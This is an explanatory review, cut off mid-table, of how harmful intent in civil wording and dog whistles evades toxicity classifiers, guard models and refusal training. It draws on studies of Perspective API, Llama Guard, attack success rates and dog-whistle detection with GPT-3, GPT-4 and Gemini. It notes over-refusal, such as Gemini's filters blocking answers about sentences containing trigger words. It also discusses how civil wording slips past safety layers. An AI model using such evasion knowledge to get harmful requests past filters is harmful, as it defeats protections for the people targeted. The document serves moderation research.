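# Harmful intent in civil language and the safety filters that miss it

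## Tone, harm and the filters that have to tell them apart

Platforms that host comments and companies that run chatbots use automated filters to catch hate speech, manipulation and requests for dangerous help. The tone of a text (how it sounds, such as hostile, courteous or flat) often matches its content (what it says about people or asks for), because people who attack others tend to be rude about it. A filter can therefore catch much harmful text by flagging harsh words, but it can also flag someone who swears about a tax bill without harming anyone and miss someone who proposes in measured prose that some group of citizens should lose its rights.

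| Tone | Content | Example | What a filter that goes by tone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Harmful | "Shut up, you welfare scroungers, nobody should let you vote." | Blocks it, correctly |
| Harsh | Harmless | "This budget is a load of crap." | Blocks it, wrongly |
| Civil | Harmful | "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote." | Lets it through, wrongly |
| Civil | Harmless | "The budget spends too little on schools." | Lets it through, correctly |

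The two sentences about welfare make the same demand, but a filter based on tone stops only the rude one. It also stops a rude complaint about a budget, even though the complaint threatens nobody. The polite demand is in the civil register, which covers polite, neutral, formal and scholarly wording, whatever its purpose. The central question about these filters is whether one that catches harshly worded harm also catches the same harm in civil wording.

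A post harms the people it addresses or describes, whereas a request to a chatbot is harmful if a full answer would help somebody do damage. Such a request may not insult anyone or mention any group.

### Incivility and intolerance

Researchers in political communication call the two dimensions incivility and intolerance. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini (2022) treats incivility as a matter of manner, which includes profanity, name-calling, shouting, and attacks on a person's character or arguments. Intolerance concerns the substance of speech that derogates, threatens or silences people because of who they are or what they believe, or that denies them rights and a place in public life. Such speech threatens their standing as equals. Hate speech is one kind of intolerance, and the civil remark about welfare and voting in the table is Rossini's example of another.

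Rossini's simple test is to remove the vulgar word or insult from a comment. This makes an uncivil comment civil without changing its substance, but it doesn't remove the attack from an intolerant comment, because the attack is in the claim itself.

These definitions rest on a political argument. Rossini points out that people in power have used charges of incivility to discredit protesters and minorities, so a rule against rudeness can fall hardest on those groups. Rude talk can also include reasons for a view. Intolerant talk has no such defence on this account, because it denies some people the equal standing that democratic discussion requires.

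To find out whether incivility and intolerance occur in different settings, Rossini collected comments on 157 political stories that Portal UOL, the largest news portal in Brazil, had shared on Facebook. The comments came from both the portal's Facebook page and the news sites that had published the stories. They covered a sample of days between February and July 2015, a time of street protests and corruption scandals. Two coders marked a sample of 12,330 of the 55,053 comments for incivility and, separately, for intolerance. Their agreement was high, at 0.83 for incivility and 0.88 for intolerance on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

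Of all comments, 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% were intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil. A perfect detector of incivility, if used to detect intolerance, would therefore have flagged more than a third of all comments, missed about half of the intolerant ones, and been wrong in roughly nine out of ten of its flags.

Incivility and intolerance also appeared in different settings. With story topic, platform and comment length held constant, the odds of incivility were 2.29 times as high in comments that expressed disagreement, and lower in direct replies to another commenter. Uncivil comments were more likely than civil ones to give reasons for an opinion (odds ratio 1.62), while intolerant comments were less likely than other comments to do so (0.80). Compared with stories outside the main topics, the odds of intolerance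 were 2.78 times as high under stories about minorities, 3.96 times as high under stories about international affairs, and less than half as high under stories about formal politics. Intolerance was also more common on Facebook than on the news sites, but incivility did not differ between them after controlling for the other factors. Rossini suspects that moderators on the news sites removed intolerant comments and tolerated rude ones. If so, the news-site figures undercount the intolerant comments people tried to post.

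The study's regression showed no significant link between intolerance and disagreement in either direction (odds ratio 0.94), so the data don't support the abstract's claim that intolerance tends to occur in homogeneous discussions. Rossini coded messages but did not measure their effects on readers, so the thesis that intolerance does more damage than rudeness rests on democratic theory.

How often harm is civil depends heavily on the material. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same pair of labels to 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, a standard research collection. Half were civil and tolerant, 31% uncivil and intolerant, 13% uncivil but tolerant, and 6% civil but intolerant. About one in six intolerant memes was therefore civil, compared with nearly half of the intolerant Brazilian comments. The meme collection is a curated benchmark, and neither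 share represents the internet at large. The gap still matters for testing filters, because a filter that relies on tone will look competent on the memes, where tone is a good guide to harm, but would fail badly on the Brazilian comments.

Human readers also have trouble telling rude content from intolerant content. In *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* (2025), a survey of 4,041 people in Austria, France, Hungary and Sweden, participants rated rude anti-immigration content as more intolerant than explicitly intolerant content. Filters are commonly trained on human ratings, so they can reproduce this confusion. Platform rules may add to it. They often don't cover discrimination, as Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues observe in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* (2024), while moderators tend to act on hateful or threatening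 speech.

### Three places for a filter

Toxicity classifiers score posts and comments. The best-known one is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and which, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will shut down after December 31, 2026. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Websites use the scores to decide whether to warn the writer, alert a moderator or hide the comment. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, which is much closer to incivility than to intolerance. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They object that it scores text without information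 about the sender, the target or the surrounding conversation, so the same words get the same score everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers label about 13,000 American political tweets for impolite style and intolerant substance, then ran Perspective on a held-out portion. Counting scores of 0.5 or more as toxic, Perspective caught 43% of the impolite tweets and 18% of the intolerant ones. Intolerance in this collection mostly meant treating the other party as traitors or enemies, which Jigsaw never built the tool to find, so the low figure reflects the limits of the concept of toxicity more than the quality of the software.

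A guard model is a separate language model that checks a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version built at Meta. The model receives a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the codes of the violated categories. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe and the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning, though neither contains a rude word. Inan and colleagues thought tools for moderating comments were a poor fit for chatbots because they do not separate the user's part from the chatbot's and each enforces one fixed policy.

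Newer guard models take in more information. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, by Nvidia's Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), describes a model that accepts a request, an image, an answer and an operator-written policy, in 12 languages. It returns safety labels and, on demand, the violated categories and a short written rationale. With the conversation and a policy to work from, a guard model could in principle judge content and disregard tone, but whether it does so needs to be tested.

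Refusal training builds the filter into the chatbot. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, so it returns either an answer or a refusal, with no separate safety score for an operator to inspect or adjust. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company combines the approaches by training its models to respond safely and adding classifiers on inputs and outputs. The model can then still refuse a dangerous request that the input classifier misses, and the output classifier can stop an answer that the chatbot should not have given. This helps most when the layers fail on different texts, and a second layer adds little if civil wording gets past all of them for the same reason.

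### Counting the errors

Suppose a toxicity classifier scores 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, 80 in harsh words and 20 in civil ones. The operator sets a threshold of 0.5, so the system blocks every post that scores 0.5 or higher. It blocks 72 of the harsh harmful posts and 4 of the civil harmful ones. The 24 harmful posts it lets through are missed harm, or false negatives, and the miss rate is 24%. The system also blocks 45 of the 900 harmless posts. These are false alarms, or false positives, at a rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 8 more harmful posts but cause 90 more false alarms. In a chatbot, the equivalent of a false alarm is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

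In practice, thresholds are often arbitrary. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who used Perspective chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting why. Jigsaw had scaled Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a comment on an ordinary website is toxic.

A filter can score well on overall accuracy and still miss a great deal of harm. One of the open models that Herrmann and colleagues trained on the memes' original labels, hateful or not, was right about 73% of the time. It missed 75% of the hateful memes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its accuracy was still respectable because it let nearly everything through and most memes in the set were harmless. When they trained the same model on separate labels for tone and content, it missed 52% of the intolerant memes, with a false alarm rate of 9%. This may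 be an improvement, but the two miss rates aren't directly comparable because the first is for hateful memes and the second is for intolerant ones.

The usual measure for chatbots is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If a guard model misses 24 out of 100 harmful requests and the chatbot refuses 14 of those, 10 get harmful answers and the rate is 10%. The rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two models and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A single human annotator arrived at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. With an evaluator that graded answers from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff for a harmful answer from 3 to 5 cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

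Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One was OpenAI's moderation tool, which had flagged 34 answers from one model that the annotator did not count as harmful. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool apparently reacted to trigger words (words with alarming connotations) in these refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many comparisons of attack success rates are not like for like. A difference between two wordings within one study, under one evaluator, is more reliable evidence than a difference between two studies.

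The last term is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained a classifier and the data it meets in use. Suppose that the people behind the 100 harmful posts start writing more civilly, and that a month later 20 of their posts are harsh and 80 civil. The unchanged classifier still catches 90% of the harsh posts and 20% of the civil ones, but that is now 18 harsh posts and 16 civil ones, so its miss rate has risen from 24% to 66%. Pendzel and colleagues found a milder case in real data. A model they trained on older collections of uncivil political posts had 23% lower recall (the share of target texts that a classifier catches) on their tweets than a model trained on the tweets themselves, largely because the older collections contained few intolerant posts.

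A published miss rate therefore depends on both the filter and the mix of wordings it was tested on. To isolate the effect of civil wording, researchers have to keep the harm the same, vary the wording, and compare the miss rates.

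## Why people put harmful intent in civil words

Some people who mean harm write civilly to get past a filter, so they have a reason to change their wording when the filter changes. Those with other reasons for writing civilly will keep doing so, however good the filter becomes.

In *The logic of indirect speech*, the best-known strategic account of veiled wording, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) try to explain why people usually hint at bribes, threats and sexual advances, although hints are inefficient and easy to misunderstand. They argue that a hint often protects a speaker who does not know whether the listener will cooperate or retaliate. Earlier theories instead treated hinting as cooperation, in which speakers spare each other's feelings.

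### Silence, a hint or an open offer

Their main example is a driver stopped by police for running a red light. A corrupt officer would take a bribe, and an honest one would arrest the driver for offering it. The driver can say nothing and accept the ticket, offer $50 openly, or remark that it might be best to take care of the matter here. A corrupt officer will take the remark as an offer. An honest officer may understand it just as well but cannot prove in court that it was a bribe offer, so the driver only gets the ticket.

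In the model, q is the share of officers who are honest. The bribe costs c₀, the ticket c₁ and an arrest c₂, each more than the one before. The probability that an officer treats the driver's words as a bribe and acts on them is p, which rises with the directness of the wording. The expected costs are:

- with a corrupt officer: y(corrupt) = c₀p + c₁(1 − p)
- with an honest officer: y(honest) = c₂p + c₁(1 − p)
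- overall: y = q · y(honest) + (1 − q) · y(corrupt)

If any given wording has the same p for both kinds of officer, a hint is never the best choice. The overall cost then changes linearly with p, so it is lowest at either p = 0 or p = 1. The driver should stay silent if q is greater than (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀) and offer the bribe openly if q is smaller. With a ticket of 100, a bribe of 50 and an arrest costing 1,000, the threshold is 50/950, or one honest officer in 19.

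Hinting pays when corrupt officers act on vaguer words than honest ones do. In the simplest version, each kind of officer has a threshold of directness, and the corrupt officer's is lower. The driver's expected cost is then:

- for silence, or words too vague for either officer: c₁
- for a hint that only corrupt officers act on: qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀
- for an offer that both act on: qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀

If half of the officers are honest, silence costs 100. An open bribe costs 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 50 = 525 on average, and a hint costs 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.

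The figure of 75 assumes that honest officers never arrest anyone for a hint. If they arrest a hinting driver with probability r, the cost of hinting rises to 75 + 450r. This equals the cost of silence, 100, when r is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Above that probability, silence costs the driver less. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of honest officers.

| Honest officers | Silence | Hint | Open bribe | Arrest risk at which the hint stops paying |
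|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 145 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 525 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 905 | 0.6% |

The officer also has to understand the hint. If only half of the corrupt officers act on it, the break-even risk in the middle row falls to 2.8%.

The model therefore depends on honest officers being slower to act. Pinker and colleagues argue that they would be, because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks, and an officer who arrests people for hints will make false arrests and lose cases in court. The harmless reading also gives the driver plausible deniability, the ability to deny that the harmful one was meant. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) gives the example of a corrupt officer who needs to be 80% sure that he has heard an offer and an honest one who needs to be 99% sure, so the driver's best wording leaves the listener's certainty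 between those levels.

### From a traffic stop to a post

Pinker and colleagues wrote about conversation, so applying their model to social media is an inference. A post's sympathetic followers correspond to the corrupt officer, and the filter to the honest one. A writer who stays silent reaches no audience, and removal of the post or a ban corresponds to arrest. The operator has a reason to set a high threshold for removal, because harmless users write similar sentences. Civil wording benefits the writer if it greatly lowers the risk of removal and most followers still get the message.

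The driver faces one officer, who may be honest or corrupt, whereas a post reaches followers and the filter together. An honest officer may understand the hint and lack only proof, but a filter that judges by tone may miss the meaning altogether. Losing a post is also usually much less serious than being arrested, so many writers have little reason to choose their words carefully.

Whether civil wording helps a harmful request succeed with a chatbot depends on where the filter sits. A separate guard model and the chatbot behind it may respond differently to the same wording, as the two officers do. With refusal training, the chatbot itself both screens the request and interprets it. The bribery model then suggests that civil wording helps only if the cues that trigger a refusal differ from those the chatbot uses to work out what the user wants.

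### Hints that fool nobody

Pinker and colleagues give two further reasons why people hint even when they face no penalty or when the listener is sure to understand.

One reason people hint is that words help define a relationship. Nobody goes to jail for bribing a head waiter, but a restaurant critic whose magazine had sent him to do it dreaded being refused, so he only hinted. A head waiter normally has authority over the tables, and an open bribe treats him as a trading partner instead. If he rejects that relationship, both people are embarrassed. A hint leaves the accepted relationship in place unless he chooses to change it.

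The other reason is that people treat explicit statements as certain and hints as slightly less than certain, even when the meaning is obvious. An explicit proposal also keeps its meaning when others repeat it, whereas a hint depends on its context. An explicit proposal also creates common knowledge, in which each person knows the meaning, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A man who invites a woman up to see his etchings can remain her friend after she declines, because neither is sure how much the other has understood. Pinker and colleagues argue that a denial only has to be possible for this purpose, not plausible.

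In 1170 Henry II of England reputedly asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. After his knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, he denied having intended it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that denials like this often succeed even when everyone knows what the speaker meant. But she argues that speakers are still answerable for a message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand the words in context, whatever the speaker later claims to have intended. A filter that scores a post without its context, as Perspective API does, cannot apply this test.

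### Experiments and objections

Lee and Pinker tested the bribery model on Harvard students, who imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic. In each of eight counties, the students learned what share of officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four wordings, from a vague apology to an open offer of money. The 23 students in the final analysis preferred vaguer wordings where more officers were honest and more direct ones where the ticket was relatively expensive. They also thought a corrupt officer was more likely to accept a hint than an honest one was to make an arrest over it, as the model requires. But many stayed fairly vague even where no officer was honest, which financial costs cannot explain. Lee and Pinker attribute this to the discomfort of treating a police officer as a trading partner.

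Another of their experiments separates hinting from politeness. They asked 114 people which wording a speaker would most likely use in several situations. 86% chose a hint for a threat, 91% for a sexual advance and 58% for a bribe. When the speaker asked a colleague for help, no more than 34% chose a hint, even if the favour was large and the colleague was a supervisor the speaker hardly knew. The most common choice for these requests was a polite, direct one.

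The difference between hinting and stating matters for filters because civil language includes both. "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote" is civil, but it states its meaning so openly that its author could not plausibly deny it. The bribery model explains why people hint at a harmful message, but not why they state one openly in civil language.

Some linguists object that the theory makes hinting too calculating. Terkourafi (2011), in *The puzzle of indirect speech*, points out that friends and members of a group also hint to each other, and suggests that they do so to underline what they share or express who they are. She proposes a theory in which speakers have several motives, which sometimes conflict. Pinker (2011), in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, agrees that hints require some cooperation and can have several functions. But he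 maintains that a hint often keeps a fact out of common knowledge, whereas Terkourafi thinks it reinforces common ground. Terkourafi (2014), in *The importance of being indirect*, argues that some indirect speech is not strategic and that some has no direct alternative.

A recent study weakly favours deniability over politeness. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) studied why people tend to hear "not good" as "bad" but don't hear "not bad" as fully "good". Participants showed this asymmetry when the speaker habitually denied implied meanings, but not when the speaker stood by them. They also showed it when the speaker was protecting their own image, but not when the speaker was protecting other people's feelings, which is the reverse of what the politeness account predicts. However, when Gotzner and Scontras analysed all the experiments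 together, the estimated asymmetry was 0.31 for the speaker who denied implied meanings (credible interval 0.01 to 0.61) and 0.24 for the considerate speaker, which is too close to clearly separate the two explanations.

### White supremacists who rarely swear

If people write civilly mainly to avoid punishment, they should be blunter among friends. *Very Fine People*, Hemphill's 2022 report for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), allows a rough check by comparing three collections of posts from 2015 to 2021. The first has 274,668 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront. The second has 755,807 posts from 2,237 Twitter accounts in a network of the "alt-right", a name that some white supremacists use for their movement. The third has 509,982 comments from Reddit's feed of popular posts and represents ordinary conversation.

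Hemphill found that the extremists swore less than ordinary users. Swear words were among the terms that most distinguished Reddit from Stormfront, and apart from one dated term for Black people, racial slurs appeared in only a few Stormfront posts. The report gives no rates for swearing, so the size of the difference is unknown. Stormfront stood out for how often its users discussed race. "White" or "whites" appeared in 19% of its posts, and "Jews" appeared in about one post in 20, compared with one in 10,000 on Reddit. Many posts on Stormfront and Twitter promoted conspiracy theories about Jewish power or a threat to white people.

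Hemphill suggests that avoiding profanity helps white supremacists look respectable and escape simple filters. Evading filters cannot be the whole explanation, because they also avoided profanity on their own forum, Stormfront, where most readers agreed with them. Their language there was much the same as on Twitter. They stated their hostility openly and named the groups they attacked. Hemphill also searched Stormfront for dog whistles (ordinary-sounding words with a second meaning for insiders) that other researchers had reported elsewhere, and found no sign of their coded use.

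Stormfront did, however, have its own rules about language. The Southern Poverty Law Center, another campaigning organisation, reports in its profile *Stormfront* that the forum's guidelines told members to avoid profanity and racial epithets, and that the forum banned slurs and Nazi symbols in the spring of 2008. Members' clean language may partly reflect these rules, and nobody can tell from the posts how they would have written without them. But the ban is also evidence about motives, because Stormfront's founder, Don Black, adopted it on a site he controlled, nine years before Perspective API existed. The Southern Poverty Law Center traces his approach to David Duke, who had urged his Ku Klux Klan followers to "get out of the cow pasture and into hotel meeting rooms".

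Rhodes (2013), in *From Slurs to Science, Racism to Revisionism*, reached a similar conclusion from a close reading of Stormfront threads on genetics and history. Members cited academic research and copied the style of scholarly argument, which Rhodes interprets as an attempt to escape the stigma of white nationalism and make it look legitimate. Anyone could read most of the forum without joining, so members were also writing for outsiders they might persuade.

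Hemphill's comparison has several weaknesses. She did not check whether the same people used Stormfront and Twitter, so she could not tell whether individuals changed their style between the two sites. Some of the Twitter accounts may have belonged to people who were not white supremacists. The finding that users discussed similar topics on both sites relies on a method of grouping posts that, as the ADL report acknowledges, is too imprecise for statistical comparisons.

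Hemphill also could not see posts that Twitter or its users had deleted. If moderators had removed the rudest ones, the remaining posts would look civil even though nobody had changed their wording. She thinks it unlikely that Twitter had removed all the profanity, but removing some of it would still exaggerate the difference from Reddit.

Reddit is a loose comparison group. Its comments were often about games and entertainment, and people may swear more in casual talk than in political argument. Hemphill had no labels for these comments, so some may have come from extremists too. A simple classifier distinguished Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy, but the two sites differ in subject and standard phrases as well as ideology. The result does not show that the classifier could find white supremacists within Reddit. Ordinary political discussion on Twitter would have been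 a closer match for the alt-right accounts.

The report's publisher, the ADL, also has a position to defend. It campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, and the report urges platforms to enforce their rules more strictly and Congress to reform the law that shields platforms from liability. Hemphill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published the project's data and code so others can check the analysis. Her main evidence that platforms miss polite hate is that the tweets stayed online long enough for her team to collect them. Twitter's filters may have missed them, or Twitter may have seen them and decided they broke no rule.

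## Coded words and dog whistles

Stormfront's users had little need for coded words because most of their readers agreed with them. Politicians and people on mainstream platforms address mixed audiences, where a dog whistle can reach supporters without alarming everyone else. In a 2019 speech against a "cosmopolitan elite", the US senator Josh Hawley said it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". Most people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish, and listeners who know this usage may hear the speech as an attack on Jews. It is not possible to tell from the words alone which meaning Hawley intended.

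*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses this speech to explain how dog whistles work, following the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready. A speaker conveys a message along with clues to a persona, the kind of person the speaker is. Insiders recognise both and combine them to reach the coded meaning. Outsiders notice only the message and take it literally, which gives the speaker plausible deniability. A filter that scores a sentence without its context is in much the same position as an outsider.

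### Dog whistles, euphemisms and respellings

Dog whistles are easy to confuse with two other kinds of indirect wording. They differ in who is supposed to miss the meaning.

| Kind of wording | Who is supposed to miss the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle | Part of the human audience | "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish" |
| Euphemism | Often nobody | "passed away" for "died" |
| Respelling or substitute word | The moderation software | "unalive" for "kill" |

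These kinds of coded language overlap. White supremacists on the forum 4chan once agreed to replace slurs with the names of technology companies. The names began as substitutes to get past moderation, but they also worked as dog whistles because outsiders saw only a brand name. Drug dealers' slang also fits two categories, since it is a euphemism to customers who know what it means and a code that hides the meaning from everyone else.

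In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sort coded expressions by how the writer encodes the meaning, regardless of purpose. They added their classification to the instructions of three language models and tested them on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky. With it, the models found coded posts, and the coded words within them, more accurately than with any of four older classifications or with none. A coded post is not necessarily harmful, however, because people also use coded language to escape censorship by authoritarian governments.

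A system may also detect a coded word but misinterpret it. In *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025), a study of slang for drugs and weapons, the general-purpose model Qwen-VL wrongly interpreted "7" as morphine.

### Where the second meaning comes from

Philosophers disagree about how a dog whistle gets its second meaning. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) distinguishes overt dog whistles, which insiders consciously recognise, from covert ones. An overt example is George W. Bush's use of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address, which fundamentalist Christians recognised as a phrase for the power of Christ and other listeners heard as ordinary political rhetoric.

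A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a prisoner who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black. Greater exposure to it made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but this effect weakened after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle loses much of its power once people think consciously about race. She adds that both overt and covert dog whistles can be unintentional.

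*Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) argues that listeners draw conclusions from code words using stereotypes they already hold, and that the words themselves have no hidden meaning. If a politician says that a programme helps inner-city families, a listener who associates the inner city with black people, and thinks badly of them, concludes that the programme helps the undeserving. The Philosophers' Magazine explains that the speaker can deny such a conclusion by disowning the belief that leads to it.

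Khoo discusses a 2007 experiment by White in which participants read about a congressman defending food stamps. Depending on the version, he said that such programmes helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version, and not in the version that named African Americans openly. The result shows that the phrase influenced people, but Khoo and Saul both expect this, so it does not show whose account is right.

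Henderson and McCready give convention a larger role than Khoo and Saul do. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, distinguishes identifying dog whistles, which only signal the speaker's persona, from enriching ones, which also change the message. The talk argues, against both Khoo and Saul, that a dog whistle needs some established usage. This seems right for "wonder-working power", which comes from a hymn and means nothing special to listeners who don't know that. It is less clearly right for "inner city", where a common stereotype may be enough to convey the message.

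The disagreement matters for moderation because a dictionary of coded meanings could help a filter only if those meanings are conventional. If listeners infer them from stereotypes, no dictionary will contain them, and a moderator has to estimate what a particular audience will conclude. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, also asks whether a speaker has to intend the coded message. If so, a single post will rarely contain enough evidence of that intent.

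### A glossary and what GPT-3 made of it

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a dictionary of 340 English dog whistles, with more than 1,000 variants, from academic work, journalism, blogs and volunteer-run wikis. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the group that uses the term, whether it belongs to formal or online language, and a real example with its source. Most entries come from the United States, and racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms are the most common. The researchers were outsiders to nearly all of the groups and could not check the entries with insiders, who had no reason to help.

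They then asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, what the terms meant. They varied whether the question included a definition of a dog whistle and whether it contained the word "secretly". Mendelsohn read all 5,760 answers and marked those that gave the covert meaning.

| Question | Answers with the covert meaning |
|---|---|
| No definition, no "secretly" | 8.5% |
| "Secretly" only | 29.6% |
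| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Both | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for 80.3% of the terms, so the model often contained the information but did not produce it without a prompt. A moderation system faces a harder problem, because nobody tells it which word in a post might be coded. GPT-3 gave the right meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal political terms, but in only 29.4% of answers about online ones. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary and 12.9% of the online ones.

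In a trial with five real examples, the newer GPT-4 correctly explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city". It missed a pun on a Nazi slogan and invented a false explanation for why the sentence was white supremacist.

In a separate experiment, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested the toxicity classifier Perspective API on 7,665 sentences. They made these by inserting an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle into 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a standard test suite. Sentences with dog whistles received lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack than those with slurs or ordinary group names, whether the dog whistles were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names, possibly because Perspective did not recognise some slurs as names for groups.

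The low scores partly reflect what Perspective measures, as they did for the intolerant tweets that Pendzel and colleagues tested. A reader who does not know the code may not find such a sentence toxic. The sentences were also artificial, so the experiment does not show how much coded hate Perspective missed on real websites.

GPT-3 is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence of how well a model from late 2026 would recognize coded language.

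### Deciding whether a term is coded

Most of the glossary's terms also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones, so a filter that blocked every post containing a term would block innocent posts too. Antisemites sometimes say "bankers" to mean Jews, for example, but the word usually refers to people who work in banking. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched for the glossary's terms in comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums and in speeches in the US Congress since 1900. They found about 7.1 million matches, and a word list could not separate the coded uses from the ordinary ones.

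Kruk and colleagues used language models to find coded uses of dog whistles. They gave the model a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked it to pick out the sentences that used the coded sense, a task linguists call word-sense disambiguation. To reduce errors, they repeated the question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On 124 hand-labelled examples, GPT-4 reached a precision of about 96%, which is the share of the sentences it picked that were in fact coded.

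Kruk and colleagues then ran GPT-4 three times on more than 100,000 of the matches. The resulting dataset, Silent Signals, has 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles, 13,220 from Reddit and 3,330 from Congress. The method kept at most about one match in six. The true share of coded uses may be higher, because the method discards doubtful cases. Still, a filter that blocked every match would probably have removed a lot of ordinary speech.

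Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the selected examples by hand and found a lower precision of 85.3%. In about another 4%, the term was a dog whistle but had a different meaning from the one in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as code for Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. In most of the remaining errors, GPT-4 recognised the coded meaning but missed that the speaker was referring to it without endorsing it, as when a congresswoman warned that Muslims feared an American war against Islam.

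The models did worse when they had to find dog whistles without being told the term. Kruk and colleagues tested this on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table compares crowd workers, who chose terms and definitions from a list of options, with GPT-4, which was given no worked examples, and Gemini, which was given a few.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
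| Say whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

Both models beat the crowd workers, who were not experts. They often noticed that something was wrong with a sentence but blamed another provocative phrase. Safety filters in Gemini's interface also blocked some answers about sentences with trigger words such as "terrorists", even after Kruk and colleagues had turned down its adjustable safety settings.

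### Finding terms that nobody has listed

Disambiguation only works for terms that somebody has already found. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces FETCH!, a benchmark for discovering new ones. A system receives a large collection of posts and 20% of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the other 80%.

The first of the three collections has about 16,000 posts from Silent Signals, all of which contain a dog whistle according to GPT-4. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third has 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contain a term from the glossary.

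Sasse and colleagues first tried existing methods for detecting euphemisms. One method, Word2Vec, finds words that occur in contexts similar to those of known terms. Others hide a known term and use a language model to predict what else could fill the gap. The results were poor, partly because these methods do not handle phrases of several words well.

Their own method, EarShot, relies on the idea that dog whistles turn up in similar posts:

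1. A model converts every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For each post with a known dog whistle, the system retrieves the most similar other post.
3. In the direct version, a language model reads the retrieved posts and lists any dog whistles it finds.
4. In the cheaper keyword version, a hate-speech classifier or a language model first discards the posts it considers harmless. A keyword program then extracts the most important words from the rest.

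The next table gives the best score for each approach on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines precision and recall (here the share of hidden terms that the system found) and gives precision more weight because a person has to review every suggestion.

| Collection | Older methods | EarShot, direct | EarShot, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
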